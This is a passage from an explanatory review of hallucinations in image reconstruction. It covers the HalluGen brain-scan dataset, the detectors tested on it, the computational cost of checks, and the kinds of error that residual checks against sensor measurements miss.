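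The update made the pictures more accurate but less realistic, with a worse FID in every task. Results on a general image collection were weaker. For blurred photographs, readers preferred the robust version eight times and the standard one three times, and they had no preference in the other 989 comparisons. The difference could easily be chance.

None of the tests used subjects chosen to be unfamiliar to the model. They show that changing the prior's step can reduce errors, but not that it would stop a model trained on traffic from replacing a horse with a familiar object. Séguy and Rodet's comparison of three methods suggests that the weight given to the measurement may matter more.

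### Hallucinations made to order

Detectors need reliably labelled examples, which are hard to get. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark hallucinated regions in 50 images. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

HalluGen avoids the need for such marking by creating hallucinations in known places. It reconstructs a brain scan from a degraded version using DPS, but treats a few small patches differently. It makes an *intrinsic* hallucination by pushing a patch away from agreement with the measurement, and an *extrinsic* one by pushing the patch away from the true image while keeping that agreement. The program checks each patch and tries again if the change is too small or of the wrong kind. The researchers made three images from each of 1,450 scans, for a total of 4,350.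 One was an ordinary reconstruction, and the other two each contained one kind of hallucination.

The two experts could not reliably tell the altered images from ordinary reconstructions, and were right 50.5 per cent of the time. Standard quality scores did little better, even with the true image available for comparison. PSNR separated hallucinated from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.59 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.51 for extrinsic ones. A new score that gives more weight to the worst patches reached AUROCs of up to 0.82 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.75 for extrinsic ones.

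Kim and colleagues then trained a detector that receives only the reconstruction and the measurement, as it would in practice. Its AUROC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.77 for extrinsic ones, but fell to 0.73 on real outputs from other restoration networks. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because people marked the real outputs by hand. The detector may also have learned to recognize traces of HalluGen's patches that real errors lack.

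HalluGen creates these hallucinations by forcing changes to images of familiar brains, so the dataset can't show whether a detector would notice an unfamiliar structure replaced by a familiar one. But HalluGen had difficulty creating visible hallucinations in smooth regions of the brain, because the diffusion model's prior kept returning the image to smooth tissue. This suggests that the same prior could erase a real lesion if the measurement didn't constrain the image enough to preserve it.

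### What the methods cost

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the use. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues note that a false alarm in a factory leads to another scan or a rejected part, while a miss can let a dangerous defect through. In medicine, a miss can delay treatment. McAllister and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for their best method. When the car drove itself 50 per cent of the time, it failed to avert 8.6 per cent of crashes, and when it drove itself 90 per cent of the time, it failed to avert 36 per cent.

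Checking a camera model's output against the original frame needs almost no computation. Other checks are much slower:

- The CT detector runs its network 642 times per scan, on top of 1,000 runs for the reconstruction itself. The weighted version doubles the 642, and the researchers consider the approach poorly suited to real-time use.
- McAllister and colleagues' method draws 100 samples to estimate each time to collision, though its networks are small.
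- The robust prior update needs at least two network runs per denoising step instead of one.

An additional sensor helps only if it registers something the first one misses. If the first sensor reports the sum of the two cells, one that reports only the left cell can distinguish (4, 0) from (2, 2), but a second sum sensor can't. Likewise, a second ordinary camera adds little in thick fog, while radar might still detect the cart. These studies did not test extra sensors, so their results can't be used to compare the benefit of an extra sensor with its price.

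### Errors that leave no residual

A residual check, which compares the output with the sensor's measurement, can't find a false detail that the sensor would not register. Within the altered patches of HalluGen's extrinsic hallucinations, the mean squared difference from the measurement was 0.003, half the 0.006 for ordinary reconstructions. But the difference from the true image was almost twice as large, at 0.041 compared with 0.022. So a residual check would have rated the false tissue as more trustworthy than the ordinary reconstruction.

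The check also fails if the sensor reading itself is false. If an image of a pedestrian is projected onto the road, a faithful reconstruction of it has a residual of zero. A prediction of the next two seconds cannot be checked until the sensor has recorded them. If a world model wrongly predicts that the cart will stop at the kerb, the error shows up in the camera images only once the cart has rolled into the road, when it may be too late to brake.

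Some errors go undetected only because the program compares latent codes, as Hansen and Wang's tokenizer residual does, instead of frames. Comparing frames would reveal a van drawn over a horse and cart in clear daylight, but not a mistake about what is behind a parked lorry. If the model removed the lorry, it could draw a pedestrian, a cyclist or an empty road in its place. Once the program put the lorry back for the comparison, every version would match the camera frame equally well.
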